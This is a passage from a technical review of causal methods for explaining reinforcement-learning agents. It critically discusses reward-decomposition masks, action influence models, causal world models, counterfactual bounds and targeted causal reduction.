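The procedure doesn't label the parts, so a person has to check afterwards which one corresponds to the gopher and which to the ground. The printed pseudo-code also seems incomplete. It updates the masks only for sparsity and orthogonality, which alone would shrink them to nothing. Presumably the real program also adjusts the masks to reduce reward-prediction error, since Lu and colleagues describe the overall objective as a balance of all four.

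Q-Mask needs an environment that reports each reward part separately, so it has no reward networks. Each Q^i receives only the masked features, and training moves

Q^i(ᾱ^i_t, a_t) towards r^i_t + γQ^i(ᾱ^i_{t+1}, a*),

where a* is the best action by the total. Lu and colleagues warn that this can create a vicious circle. Bad masks make it hard to learn a good policy, and a bad policy collects data that contain little information for improving the masks.

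| | R-Mask | Q-Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it needs | total only | each part |
| What the masked features predict | immediate reward | long-term value |
| What the policy receives | full frame | masked features |

The last row matters most for explanation. In Q-Mask, the masks lie on the path from the frame to the action, so a feature with a weight of zero cannot directly affect the choice. But the mask network computes its weights from the frame, so an object whose features are masked out can still affect the choice through the weights of other features. For example, a Q-Mask version of the cart could give the lamp's features a weight of zero but use the lamp to set the weight of a nearby patch of wall. The patch would then pass on the state of the lamp, while the mask would show only the wall.

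### A grid with known answers

The correct mask for a video game is hard to determine, so Lu and colleagues also tested the method on *Monster-Treasure*, a small task whose ideal masks follow from the rules. The agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid that contains a monster and a treasure in random places. It earns 2 points for reaching the treasure and loses 2 for landing on the monster. The state consists of six coordinates.

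| Reward part | Agent x and y | Monster x and y | Treasure x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Monster | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A mask score measured how far the learned masks were from perfect masks, which score 0, and Lu and colleagues count scores below 1 as effective. Q-Mask averaged 0.507 (standard deviation 0.302), and R-Mask averaged 1.913 (standard deviation 1.133). R-Mask's treasure mask kept some weight on the monster's coordinates. Yet R-Mask's agents had a slightly higher average return, 2 against 1.97. An R-Mask agent can play perfectly with bad masks because its policy never receives the masked features.

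Q-Mask's better mask score may be a sign that feeding the agent masked features helps to separate the factors, as Lu and colleagues take it to be. But Q-Mask also had the separate rewards, while R-Mask had to work them out from the total. The experiment cannot distinguish the effects of these two advantages. Testing a version of R-Mask that was given the separate rewards would have done so.

The reward predictions show how much harder R-Mask's task is. In one state, the agent has the monster on its left and the treasure on its right.

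| Action | Predicted treasure part | Predicted monster part | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 | 2 |
| Down | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Left | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 | −2 |
| Up | 0.312 | −0.295 | 0.017 | 0 |

The totals are nearly right, but the treasure part is about 0.3 too high for every action and the monster part is 0.2 to 0.3 too low. The errors mostly cancel in the total, which is all the reward networks have to fit. They also largely cancel when comparing two actions, so a difference explanation would still be usable here. But the size of a single part means little by itself, and the data alone do not determine how the networks divide the reward.

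These ideal masks are also a flawed standard for judging Q-Mask because they list what each immediate reward depends on, whereas Q-Mask predicts long-term values. Suppose the treasure is two cells to the right. With a discount factor of 0.95, which Lu and colleagues used for the Atari games, the treasure is worth 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 to an agent with a clear path. If the monster is in the cell between them, the agent needs four steps instead of two, and the treasure is worth 2 × 0.95³ ≈ 1.71. The treasure's value therefore depends on the monster's position, which a Q-Mask agent with ideal masks could not represent. This could account for part of Q-Mask's small loss in return, which Lu and colleagues attribute to masks that hide relevant information early in training.

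### Results on *Gopher* and *MsPacman*

The main experiments used two Atari games. *Gopher* has two reward parts. *MsPacman* has three: 0.25 for eating a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for a ghost, which the player can eat only after taking a pill. Lu and colleagues compared each method with a "Lite" version that leaves out the sparsity and orthogonality objectives.

| Game | Method | Fidelity (%) | Sparsity | Orthogonality | Return |
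|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gopher* | R-Mask | 84.58 ± 0.64 | 0.106 | 9.43 | 14.54 ± 2.04 |
| *Gopher* | R-Mask Lite | 79.92 ± 0.95 | 0.488 | 2.8 | 12.48 ± 0.83 |
| *Gopher* | Q-Mask | – | 0.782 | −0.24 | 13.56 ± 2.58 |
| *Gopher* | Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.468 | 5.63 | 12.17 ± 3.06 |
| *MsPacman* | R-Mask | 65.75 ± 0.85 | 0.435 | −8.449 | 27.86 ± 0.59 |
| *MsPacman* | R-Mask Lite | 88.16 ± 0.09 | 0.932 | 32.74 | 29.65 ± 0.16 |
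| *MsPacman* | Q-Mask | – | 0.00034 | 27.42 | 19.75 ± 0.11 |
| *MsPacman* | Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.826 | 41.06 | 29.94 ± 0.16 |

High fidelity and low sparsity scores are better. Q-Mask has no fidelity score, presumably because its agent always acts on the masked features.

R-Mask achieved the best result on *Gopher*, where its masks kept 10.6% of the state and still reproduced 84.58% of the agent's actions. The Lite masks kept 48.8% and reproduced fewer. This is real but indirect evidence about the policy, because the test runs the agent's own value networks on the masked input. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to random masks that also keep 10.6%, since an agent that often repeats one action will match its original choices fairly often by chance.

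On *MsPacman*, the extra objectives made the masks sparser but lowered fidelity from 88.16% to 65.75%, so the agent's action changed in about a third of frames. The masks may have removed something the policy uses, but some of the changes may occur only because R-Mask trains the value networks on full frames and they handle unfamiliar masked frames badly.

Q-Mask's sparsity scores are strange. On *Gopher*, adding an objective for sparser masks raised the score from 0.468 to 0.782, although sparser masks should score lower. On *MsPacman* the score was only 0.00034, probably because the masks gave tiny weights to many features and the value networks then amplified them. If so, the score measures how small the weights are rather than how much of the image the agent uses. As a share of an 84 by 84 image, 0.00034 would be about two pixels, too few to navigate the maze, yet the agent earned 19.75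 points, two-thirds of what the Lite version earned.

The masks did not always worsen play. Lu and colleagues also list game scores after 10 million steps, but warn that the comparison is rough.

| Agent | *Gopher* | *MsPacman* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning agent (their version) | 8,338 | 6,132 |
| Reward decomposition alone | 7,881 | 5,810 |
| R-Mask | 8,671 | 6,962 |
| Q-Mask | 8,079 | 5,818 |

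R-Mask did best on both games by this measure, but its best return on *Gopher* was slightly lower than that of plain reward decomposition (14.54 against 15.62). The ranges overlap, so these comparisons support only the claim that R-Mask plays about as well as an ordinary agent.

### The orthogonality scores

The orthogonality column is hard to use because the overlap formula is wrong and the statements about which scores are good contradict each other. Lu and colleagues posted the first version in December 2023, and their revision of 1 April 2024 still has the same table and both faults.

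The scores cannot come from that formula. Neither the combined area it gives nor an overlap can be negative, but the table contains −0.24 and −8.449. As a share of the state, neither quantity can exceed 1 for a pair of masks with weights up to 1. *MsPacman* has only three pairs, yet its scores reach 41.06. The scores may instead be estimates of mutual information. True mutual information is never negative, but Lu and colleagues approximate its entropy terms separately, and errors in these approximations could make the estimate negative.

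Lu and colleagues describe R-Mask Lite masks with a score of 32.74 as closely resembling one another, which implies that high scores mean similar masks. If so, the extra objectives separated the masks in three of the four comparisons and failed for R-Mask on *Gopher*. If high scores instead mean distinct masks, as the table's caption states, the objectives worked only for R-Mask on *Gopher*. Neither reading fits all of the paper's observations. R-Mask has the lowest score of all on *MsPacman*, which on the first reading means the most distinct masks, but Lu and colleagues observe that its ghost and pill masks often look alike.

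The column therefore provides no usable evidence that the method separates the factors. The fidelity, sparsity and return figures do not depend on this column. Anyone with the learned masks could settle the question by computing the overlap directly, adding up the smaller of the two weights for each feature and dividing by the number of features.

### Reading a mask

Lu and colleagues also interpret individual frames. In the *Gopher* frame where the farmer moves left, one mask covers the farmer and the gopher, and the other covers the ground. In the next frame the agent earns 0.95 for hitting the gopher and filling the hole at the same time. The reward networks predict 0.827 for the gopher part and 0.199 for the ground part, close to the true 0.8 and 0.15. As the farmer approaches, the masks follow and shrink. Lu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the agent is setting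 up a double reward.

In *MsPacman*, a mask covers Pac-Man and a blue ghost below, and it expands as the two come together. The paper presents this as showing why the agent moves down. Since a contracting mask was used to support the explanation in the other game, either change seems to count as confirmation, because nobody stated beforehand which one to expect. The caption for the frame also describes the downward move first as evading the ghost and then as colliding with it for a reward. A viewer who already knows what happened next can fit an explanation to many different masks.

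The comparison with simpler methods is visual too. An agent trained to predict reward parts from the full frame, without masks or known parts, produced saliency maps that highlighted a passing bird or had no clear focus, whereas R-Mask's masks covered the farmer and the gopher. R-Mask's pictures look more sensible, but people judge that by how they would play, and the agent might be reacting to the bird. Without a user study, there is also no evidence that the masks help anyone predict the agent's actions.

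### Reward prediction and the policy

R-Mask's masks show which features are enough to predict the immediate reward. The policy acts on the full frame and can use anything in it, although Lu and colleagues present the masks as explanations of the agent's decisions. The masks influence the policy only during training, when the predicted reward parts serve as targets for the values.

In the cart's training runs, either the lamp or the spill is enough to predict collisions, so the sparsity objective would favour whichever takes up fewer features. If the lamp covers 400 pixels and the spill 800, R-Mask would probably highlight the lamp, which happens to be what the cart follows. If the spill covered fewer than 400 pixels, R-Mask would highlight the spill, even though the policy was the same.

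Delayed rewards cause a similar problem. Suppose Pac-Man turns towards an energy pill five steps away. No action earns the pill's reward immediately, so an empty mask would predict this part of the reward perfectly, even though the pill explains the turn. The mask may still highlight the pill, because the network has learned to do so in frames where Pac-Man is next to one, but the objective doesn't require it. Lu and colleagues recommend explaining "critical" states, in which the best action is worth at least 10% or 15% more than the second best. Many of these states come before a reward arrives, when R-Mask's training constrains the masks least.

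The scoreboard raises the same issue. It does not cause rewards, so it makes sense to exclude it from a causal model of the game, but the first saliency map suggests that it might still affect the agent. The score could tell a network how far the game has progressed and therefore how fast the gopher will move. Lu and colleagues also suggest that Q-Mask may lead an agent to link its rewarding behaviour to changes in the displayed score. If the score does affect the agent, removing the scoreboard in advance would hide a real cause of its actions, just as removing the lamp would for the cart. Changing the digits in a frame and rerunning the policy would test this.

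Choosing β automatically would not solve this. In *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate the underlying state from noise by requiring the learned state to preserve both the transitions and the rewards. They guarantee that the result is faithful to the environment's dynamics, without anyone having to specify the noise by hand. But these two constraints define noise by its role in the environment, so a trained policy could still react to that noise.

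Q-Mask avoids most of these objections because its policy acts on the masked features. But it produces a new agent, which earned a third less than the Lite version on *MsPacman*. As described, neither method explains an agent that someone else has already trained.

For such an agent, it would make more sense to fit the mask to the policy itself, by keeping π fixed and minimising

E[ D( π(· | s), π(· | m(s) · s) ) ] + c · |m(s)|,

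where D measures how much the action probabilities differ and c sets the price of keeping more of the picture. This formula contains no reward, so the lamp would count for as much as it matters to the cart's choice. Small weights would also be less of a problem, because a fixed policy cannot learn to amplify them. The training images would still have to include cases where the lamp and the hazard differ, and a mask can still create pictures unlike any the policy has met.

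### Limits and later work

Lu and colleagues list several limits of their method. It assumes several kinds of reward, but many tasks have only one. Training would take a lot of computation if the reward had many parts. An early version of the paper includes one example from *Riverraid*, an Atari game whose reward has five parts, but no measurements. They also accept that making the factors fully invariant may be impossible in complex tasks.

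Rewards that depend on each other are a further difficulty. In *MsPacman*, the player can earn the ghost reward only after the pill reward, because the pill makes ghosts edible, so the two rewards don't have separate factors. Lu and colleagues say that this violates their assumption that the rewards add up, but the rewards still do. The networks also predicted the dot reward poorly because it is small compared with the ghost reward, and a compact mask rarely fits the dots because they are spread across the maze.

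For tasks with a single reward, Lu and colleagues propose also learning how the environment changes, to get more information about the factors. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) takes a similar approach. It first learns masks that show which state variables and actions influence the next state, then trains a reward model on the masked state. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns masks that show which state and action variables influence the reward, and builds them into the reward function. Both papers aim for faster or better learning rather than explanation. Their masks apply to variables, which makes them easier to read than an image mask if the variables have names. But the masks describe the environment, so they also miss the lamp.

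Direct successors to R-Mask and Q-Mask are harder to find. The project page *Causal and Language-Based RL Interpretability* lists the 2024 paper and one 2025 publication on whether language models can reason about reinforcement-learning agents from their interaction histories. The causal method that Kekić and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in April 2026 is designed to explain the outcomes of whole episodes and does not need separate reward channels or image masks.

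## Answering why and why-not questions with a causal model

A mask can show which part of the screen matters, but someone who asks "why did you do that?" usually expects an answer in words. If the state consists of named variables, such as the number of workers or barracks in a strategy game, a causal model over those variables can supply that answer. A program follows the model's arrows from the action to the reward and puts the variables along the path into a sentence.

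### Actions on the edges of a graph

The action influence model of Madumal and colleagues is a structural causal model with an action attached to each arrow in its graph. A variable X has a separate equation F_{X.A} for each action A that affects it, whereas an ordinary causal model has one equation per variable.

The main example is a simplified version of *StarCraft II*, a game in which players build a base and an army to destroy the opponent's. The agent has four actions, and the model has nine state variables. When the agent builds a supply depot, an equation computes the new number of depots from the number of workers. The number of allied units depends on the depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains units. The variables with no outgoing arrows, destroyed units and destroyed buildings, represent the reward.

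A person has to draw the graph, but Madumal and colleagues argue that specifying which way the arrows point is much easier than modeling the whole environment. During training, the program stores each step the agent takes and fits the equations to these records by regression. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equations for that action.

To explain an action, the program starts at the variable the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the reward. For building a depot, the chain is

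depots → allied units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

Long chains would overwhelm the user, so the "minimally complete" explanation keeps only the first variable, the variables just before the reward, and the reward itself. The chain in this example is short enough that the explanation includes all of it.

### A worked "why not" question

Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 allied units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds another depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program answers in four steps:

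1. It finds the chain for the actual action, which starts at depots.
2. It finds the chain for the alternative, which starts at barracks and then also runs through allied units to the two reward variables.
3. It computes a counterfactual state in which building barracks would have been the better choice. This state has 3 depots, and the other numbers stay the same.
4. It keeps only what differs between the two cases, which is 1 depot against 3, and adds the reward variables.

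A template turns the result into a sentence: building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

This sentence leaves out the number 3, which is the most informative part. The comparison implies that the agent would have built barracks if it had already had three depots, and one could test this by changing the number of depots and rerunning the policy. It is also unclear where the 3 comes from, because the printed definition recomputes only the variables that come after the alternative action in its chain, and depots are not among them. Elsewhere the paper calls 3 the "optimal" number of depots at that moment but gives no formula for finding it.

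### Predicting the agent on six tasks

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the model could predict the agent's next action. For each equation, the program predicts the variable's next value and compares it with the current one. It then picks the action attached to the equation with the largest difference. They reasoned that a good agent will take the action with the biggest impact. They tried three kinds of regression for the equations.

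| Task | State variables / actions | Linear | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 / 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| *StarCraft II* | 9 / 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |

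The model did worst on BipedalWalker because the model requires a finite list of actions and BipedalWalker's actions are continuous. The other scores are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as always predicting the agent's most common action. A high score in *StarCraft II* also doesn't confirm that the individual arrows are correct, since the prediction uses only the sizes of the gaps.

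### The study of 120 people

The same paper reports an experiment on whether the explanations help people. Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through an online work platform and divided them evenly among four conditions:

- gameplay videos without explanations;
- explanations that name a relevant variable, such as "this action is likely to increase variable P";
- explanations from the action influence model;
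- a more detailed version of the model that includes the agent's low-level actions.

Each participant watched five short clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about them. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so the maximum was 16.

The average score was 10.90 with the action influence model, 10.20 with the detailed version, 8.97 with relevant variables and 8.53 without explanations. Scores with the action influence model were 2.4 points higher than without explanations (confidence interval 0.5 to 4.3, p = 0.006) and about 2 points higher than with relevant variables (confidence interval 0.1 to 3.8, p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from any other condition.

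People given the model's explanations got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, compared with about 4.2 for people without explanations. This is a real improvement, but the group with explanations still got almost a third wrong. They did slightly worse when the agent's behaviour was new and they had to combine chains from different clips.

Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. The table shows how much higher the model's average rating was than each baseline's.

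| Rating | Against no explanation | Against relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 (p = 0.061) | 0.87 (p = 0.012) |
| Sufficiently detailed | 0.75 (p = 0.039) | 1.01 (p = 0.002) |
| Satisfying | 0.63 (p = 0.082) | 0.74 (p = 0.029) |
| Helped me understand | 0.33 (p = 0.497) | 0.40 (p = 0.316) |

Satisfaction therefore improved mainly over the relevant-variable explanations, which people rated below no explanation. Ratings for understanding did not improve significantly, even though prediction scores did.

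Trust did not improve significantly on any of its four measures: people's confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If the agent is not trustworthy, the result does not count against the explanations, because a good explanation of a poor agent should not make people trust it more.

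### Learning the graph from data

Drawing the graph by hand limits the method to environments that somebody already understands. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn it from the agent's experience instead. The inputs to their model are the current state variables and the action variables. The outputs are the next state's variables and other results of the step, such as a crash. Much as in Causal Bisimulation Modeling, the method draws an arrow from input u_i to output v_j if the two remain dependent when all the other inputs are known:

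u_i ⊥̸ v_j | all other inputs.

Holding the other inputs fixed is necessary because the policy creates correlations. If a spacecraft fires its engine whenever it is falling fast, its speed will be correlated with everything the engine affects. Yu and colleagues prove that the rule finds the correct graph if the outputs are independent of each other given the inputs and no real dependence is hidden by effects that cancel out.

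One graph covers all actions, so the method still has to work out which arrows matter for a particular action. For each output, a neural network gives every parent variable i an attention weight:

α_i = exp(k_i · q) / (1 + Σ_j exp(k_j · q)).

The network learns a vector k_i for each variable and computes q from the action. The 1 leaves a share for the action itself. An arrow counts as active if its weight exceeds a chosen threshold.

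These weights depend only on the action, so an arrow that is active for "build barracks" in one state is active for that action in every state. The model cannot represent that money matters to this action only when the player is short of it. As with the masks for *Gopher*, a small weight does not necessarily mean a small influence.

In an artificial environment with misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies for individual actions. Learning a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0%, and attention without a learned graph recovered 90.0%. In a *StarCraft II* task, attention alone produced unreasonable chains, including one in which the number of supply depots grew naturally with time.

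### Chains over several steps

To explain an action, the program uses the model and the policy to simulate the most likely next few steps. It then copies the causal graph for each step and looks for paths from the current state to the reward. In the first step's copy, it keeps only the arrows into variables that the chosen action can affect.

Yu and colleagues demonstrate this on a *StarCraft II* task that gives the player 1 point for each marine it produces. The agent builds supply depots, which raises their number from 7 to 11 and lowers its money from 505 to 330. After two steps it has 3 barracks instead of 1, after three steps it has 6, and after four steps the number of marines has risen from 0 to 6. The short explanation is that the agent builds depots because this leads to six more marines four steps later.

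The learned graph has no arrow from workers to money, although more workers collect more minerals. Yu and colleagues think the agent had not tried building workers often enough to reveal the connection. A missing arrow may therefore mean only that the data were too limited.

A sparse graph is easier to read, but it gives the model less information for its predictions. To test whether this hurts training, Yu and colleagues trained agents on experience simulated by their model and compared them with agents trained on dense models, which use every input to predict every output. The rewards were very close in all four environments. Agents trained on the sparse model also learned faster than agents without any model in two environments and reached higher rewards in the marine task. Because these comparisons measure reward, they show that the model is accurate enough for training but don't establish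 that every arrow in the graph is correct.

The method also needs someone to supply a factorisation, which is a list of separate variables that describe the state and the action. The game's interface provides hundreds of variables, too many for the independence tests, so Yu and colleagues chose six and reduced the action to the choice of which unit to build. A person still has to select the variables, but no longer has to specify the causal links between them.

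### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) argues that attaching actions to arrows works badly when a player controls many units. Attacking units can only attack, so the arrow from them to the enemy's base is always present and gives a viewer no new information. The paper's graph uses arrows without actions to connect concepts chosen by experts, such as the number of units of each type. For every pair of concepts, a statistical model estimates how one affects the change in the other when the remaining concepts are held fixed. The method draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

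In one position from *MicroRTS*, a small strategy game, the graph links blue barracks to blue ranged units, and blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. Blue heavy units also reduce the number of red heavy units, but blue ranged and blue heavy units reduce each other's numbers, which suggests a trade-off in what the agent produces. The effect of blue ranged units on blue heavy units is −0.88, and the reverse effect is −0.55. Zhang and colleagues conclude that building ranged units is a promising way to weaken the red side.

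Zhang and colleagues also include the agent's action as a variable in their prediction tests, with arrows into it from the state, so the graph describes the policy as well as the environment. The graph correctly predicted 91.4% of actions on CartPole, 88.7% on LunarLander and 86.0% on a version of *MicroRTS*. An ordinary decision tree scored 94.1%, 85.1% and 80.3%. The test excluded cases where the graph showed no cause for the action, so the scores do not cover all of the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues say their models describe the policy's behaviour over the collected runs, not the agent's internal reasoning.

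*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead learns a model s′ = f(s, a) of the environment alongside the policy and uses the gradient ∂s′/∂s to measure which features matter. Its explanations varied 82% less across similar states than random attributions did. This is a weak test, since almost any systematic method would be more stable than random numbers. Another limitation is that the gradient measures how the next state depends on the current one and does not involve the policy.

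*Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) answers questions such as why the video-game character Mario jumped on an enemy. The answers are in words, with one part that looks back in time and one that looks ahead. The paper adds the condition that one must be willing to consider the graphs causal.

### Does the agent act on these effects?

Action influence models and causal world models model the environment, so they explain an agent's choice only if the agent chooses its actions for their effects. Suppose a script builds a supply depot every 30 seconds, regardless of what else happens in the game. The action influence model would explain each depot with the same chain through allied units to destroyed buildings, because the chain's definition does not involve the policy.

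The model's 94.7% accuracy in predicting the agent's actions in *StarCraft II* is some evidence that the agent behaves as if it chose actions for their effects in the graph. But the corridor cart also behaves as if it were responding to hazards until someone switches off the lamp. The prediction test would be more convincing on states where acting on the effects and following a simpler cue lead to different actions.

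Yu and colleagues also reply that their explanations are more faithful to what the agent intends because the same model both trains the agent and explains it. This argument has some force in the marine task, where the policy learned from simulated experience in which workers brought in no extra money, so the missing arrow may help explain why the agent did not learn to build workers. But this explains how training shaped the policy, while the finished policy is a neural network that picks an action without using the causal model and may rely on a shortcut that worked in the simulations. The argument also does not apply to their continuous LunarLander example, where they fitted the model to an agent that was already trained.

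The argument is strongest for an agent that plans, using the model to simulate the results of each action before choosing one, because changing an arrow in the model can directly change the action. For other agents, the explanation needs a separate model of the policy. Saulières describes a later method by Madumal and colleagues that adds a decision tree for this purpose but still relies on a hand-made causal graph.

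### When the environment is random

Another objection concerns questions about what would have happened. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and each pays out half the time. It pulls the left lever and gets nothing. Whether the right lever would have paid out depends on how the machine works.

| Mechanism | Chance that the right lever would have paid |
|---|---|
| The machine puts a prize behind exactly one lever, at random | 1 |
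| One coin toss decides whether both levers pay or neither does | 0 |
| Each lever has its own coin toss | 0.5 |

All three machines produce the same data, because the agent can pull only one lever at a time and each lever pays out half the time. For a machine that switches at random between the first two mechanisms, the answer can be anything between 0 and 1. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) makes the general point that even a fully specified Markov decision process is compatible with several causal models that imply different counterfactuals.

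The data do sometimes narrow the range. If the first action succeeds with probability p and the second with probability q, and the first has failed, the chance that the second would have succeeded lies between

max(0, (q − p) / (1 − p)) and min(1, q / (1 − p)).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the chance is at least 0.8. With p = q = 0.5, it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives the tightest possible limits for several such quantities from experimental and observational data.

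One response is to ask a different question, such as "How often does the right lever give a reward?", which has a definite answer. An action influence model answers roughly this kind of question, because its equations predict a single typical value and ignore the noise.

Yu and colleagues' contrastive explanations are more vulnerable because they compare the actual result with the most likely result of the alternative. For example, an agent might pull a lever that gives a prize 10% of the time and win, when the other lever gives a prize 40% of the time. The most likely result of the other lever is no prize, so the comparison would attribute the win to the agent's choice even though it was mostly luck. Comparing the average results of both actions would avoid this.

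### What the Gumbel-max model settles

Answering a question about the particular case requires a further assumption. With two actions and two outcomes, the usual one is monotonicity, meaning the action that does better on average never does worse in any single case. This fixes the answer at the lower limit, which is 0.8 in the example with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9.

Most environments have more than two possible next states, and Oberst and Sontag propose the Gumbel-max model for them. It gives every possible outcome j a score and selects the highest:

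outcome = argmax_j [ log P(j | s, a) + g_j ].

Each g_j is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each outcome occur with exactly its specified probability. To answer a counterfactual question, one draws noise values consistent with what happened and keeps them fixed. One then replaces the probabilities with those for the other action and finds which outcome now has the highest score.

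The model guarantees a property called counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, another action could have led to outcome j instead only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with an example in which the second of four outcomes occurred.

| Outcome | Probability under the actual action | Probability under the alternative |
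|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 (occurred) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One causal model that fits these probabilities implies that the alternative action would certainly have led to outcome 3, even though that action makes outcome 3 less likely. Another implies that it would have led to outcome 4. Counterfactual stability rules out outcome 3. Under the Gumbel-max model, the alternative action would have led to outcome 2 again with probability about 0.77 and to outcome 4 with probability about 0.23.

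The drawback is that no data can test this choice. Under the Gumbel-max model, the right lever would certainly have failed too, because switching levers does not change any probability. This is correct if one coin toss controls both levers, but completely wrong if there is always a prize behind one of them. Choosing between these answers requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

The model can still help people find mistakes. Oberst and Sontag simulated sepsis treatment, with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death, and trained a policy on records that left out glucose and diabetes. Over 100 repetitions, the learned model predicted an average reward of 0.81 for the new policy, but the policy's true average was −0.27, worse than the 0.31 for the treatment in the records. The counterfactual estimates were also too optimistic, but Oberst and Sontag used them to pick out the 10% of cases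 in which the patient died and, according to the model, the new policy would probably have saved them. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor who read the patient's chart could have spotted this error.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, prefer to compute the range of answers that different causal models allow. In one small example, an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.6, and the agent could have reached that state from its actual position but did not. The Gumbel-max model raises the probability to 0.65 in the counterfactual case, which Lally and colleagues consider unreasonable. Without any assumptions, the counterfactual probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

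Lally and colleagues therefore combine counterfactual stability with counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that occurred cannot become less likely in the counterfactual case, and one that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. The two conditions fix the probability at 0.6 in this example. In general they leave a range of probabilities, and the researchers choose the policy that does best in the worst case. Using their formulas is also 4 to 251 times faster than using the Gumbel-max model.

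The conditions still rule out some possible machines. For the two levers, stability alone makes the answer 0, so the range excludes the machine that always has a prize behind one lever. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) studies a weaker form of monotonicity, in which the better action doesn't lower the chance of success under any hidden condition. Data can contradict this weaker assumption, but the assumption usually gives a range whose lower end is the answer under ordinary monotonicity.

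The transition probabilities are often estimates. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, give the example of a change in dosage that would have saved a patient according to the best estimate, but not according to other probabilities that fit the data. They replace each probability with an interval and look for the fewest changes of action that would have reached a chosen total reward under every model the intervals allow. This guarantee still depends on the two conditions on counterfactuals.

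## Finding what makes an episode succeed or fail

An action influence model explains one choice at a time. But a robot arm playing table tennis makes about a hundred small choices before it hits the ball, and its owner may care more about why some returns land on target and others miss than about any single choice. Kekić and colleagues address this question with a method called nonlinear targeted causal reduction, which doesn't require anyone to draw a causal graph first. They run a trained agent many times, disturb its actions at random, and learn a single number Z for each episode that accounts for how the disturbances change the reward.

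### Replacing a large causal model with a small one

A causal model reduction maps a detailed causal model to one with fewer variables. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes the ideal case, an exact transformation, in which the two models agree perfectly on the effects of interventions. The small model's variables can be averages, for example. The models have to agree only on the interventions one allows. In an example from *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), the small model contains just the total vote of each of three groups. The transformation is exact as long as nobody intervenes on a single vote. It is unclear how such an intervention should change the totals, since a total also depends on how everyone else votes.

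*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) narrowed the search for good summaries to the causes of an outcome Y chosen by the user. The motivating example is a set of weights joined by springs and pushed by random forces. Predicting the path of each weight takes a full simulation, but the horizontal speed of the centre of mass depends only on the sum of the horizontal forces over time.

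The method relies on soft interventions called shifts, which add an amount i to a variable's equation:

X := f(causes of X, noise) + i.

The method shifts variables, which lets the effects of changes at all time steps reach the outcome. If it fixed variables at constants instead, a change at one step could hide the effects of earlier changes.

In the 2023 version, both maps are weighted sums. The map τ turns the detailed variables into Z, and ω turns the shifts into J, the amount by which Z should move. The small model is then Y = αZ + β + noise. For example, in a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y where each variable equals the previous one plus noise, the exact solution has weights τ = (0, 0, 1) and ω = (1, 1, 1). τ needs only X₃ because X₁ and X₂ affect Y through it. Shifting any of the three variables changes Y, so all three have weight in ω, and a variable with zero weight in τ can still affect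 Y.

Kekić and colleagues tried this linear version on two physical simulations. In the first, a ball with friction rolls in a landscape with two valleys, and Y describes the valley in which it stops. The method concentrated its weights on the moments just before the ball reached the hump, when a push could still change the result, even though the ball's position near the end would predict Y best. In the second, four unequal masses joined by springs moved freely, and the researchers used the method to look for two causes of their overall speed. It found the motion of the centre of mass in the two directions, with weights in ω proportional to the masses, as the physics requires.

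### From a policy to two variables

For a trained policy, the detailed model contains every state, action and reward in an episode. The procedure has four steps:

1. At each time step, the policy picks an action A_t, and the program adds a small random shift δA_t before passing it to the environment.
2. The program records the states, actions and rewards. It repeats the same sequence of shifts in 100 episodes with fresh randomness, then draws a new sequence.
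3. It adds up the rewards to get the outcome Y.
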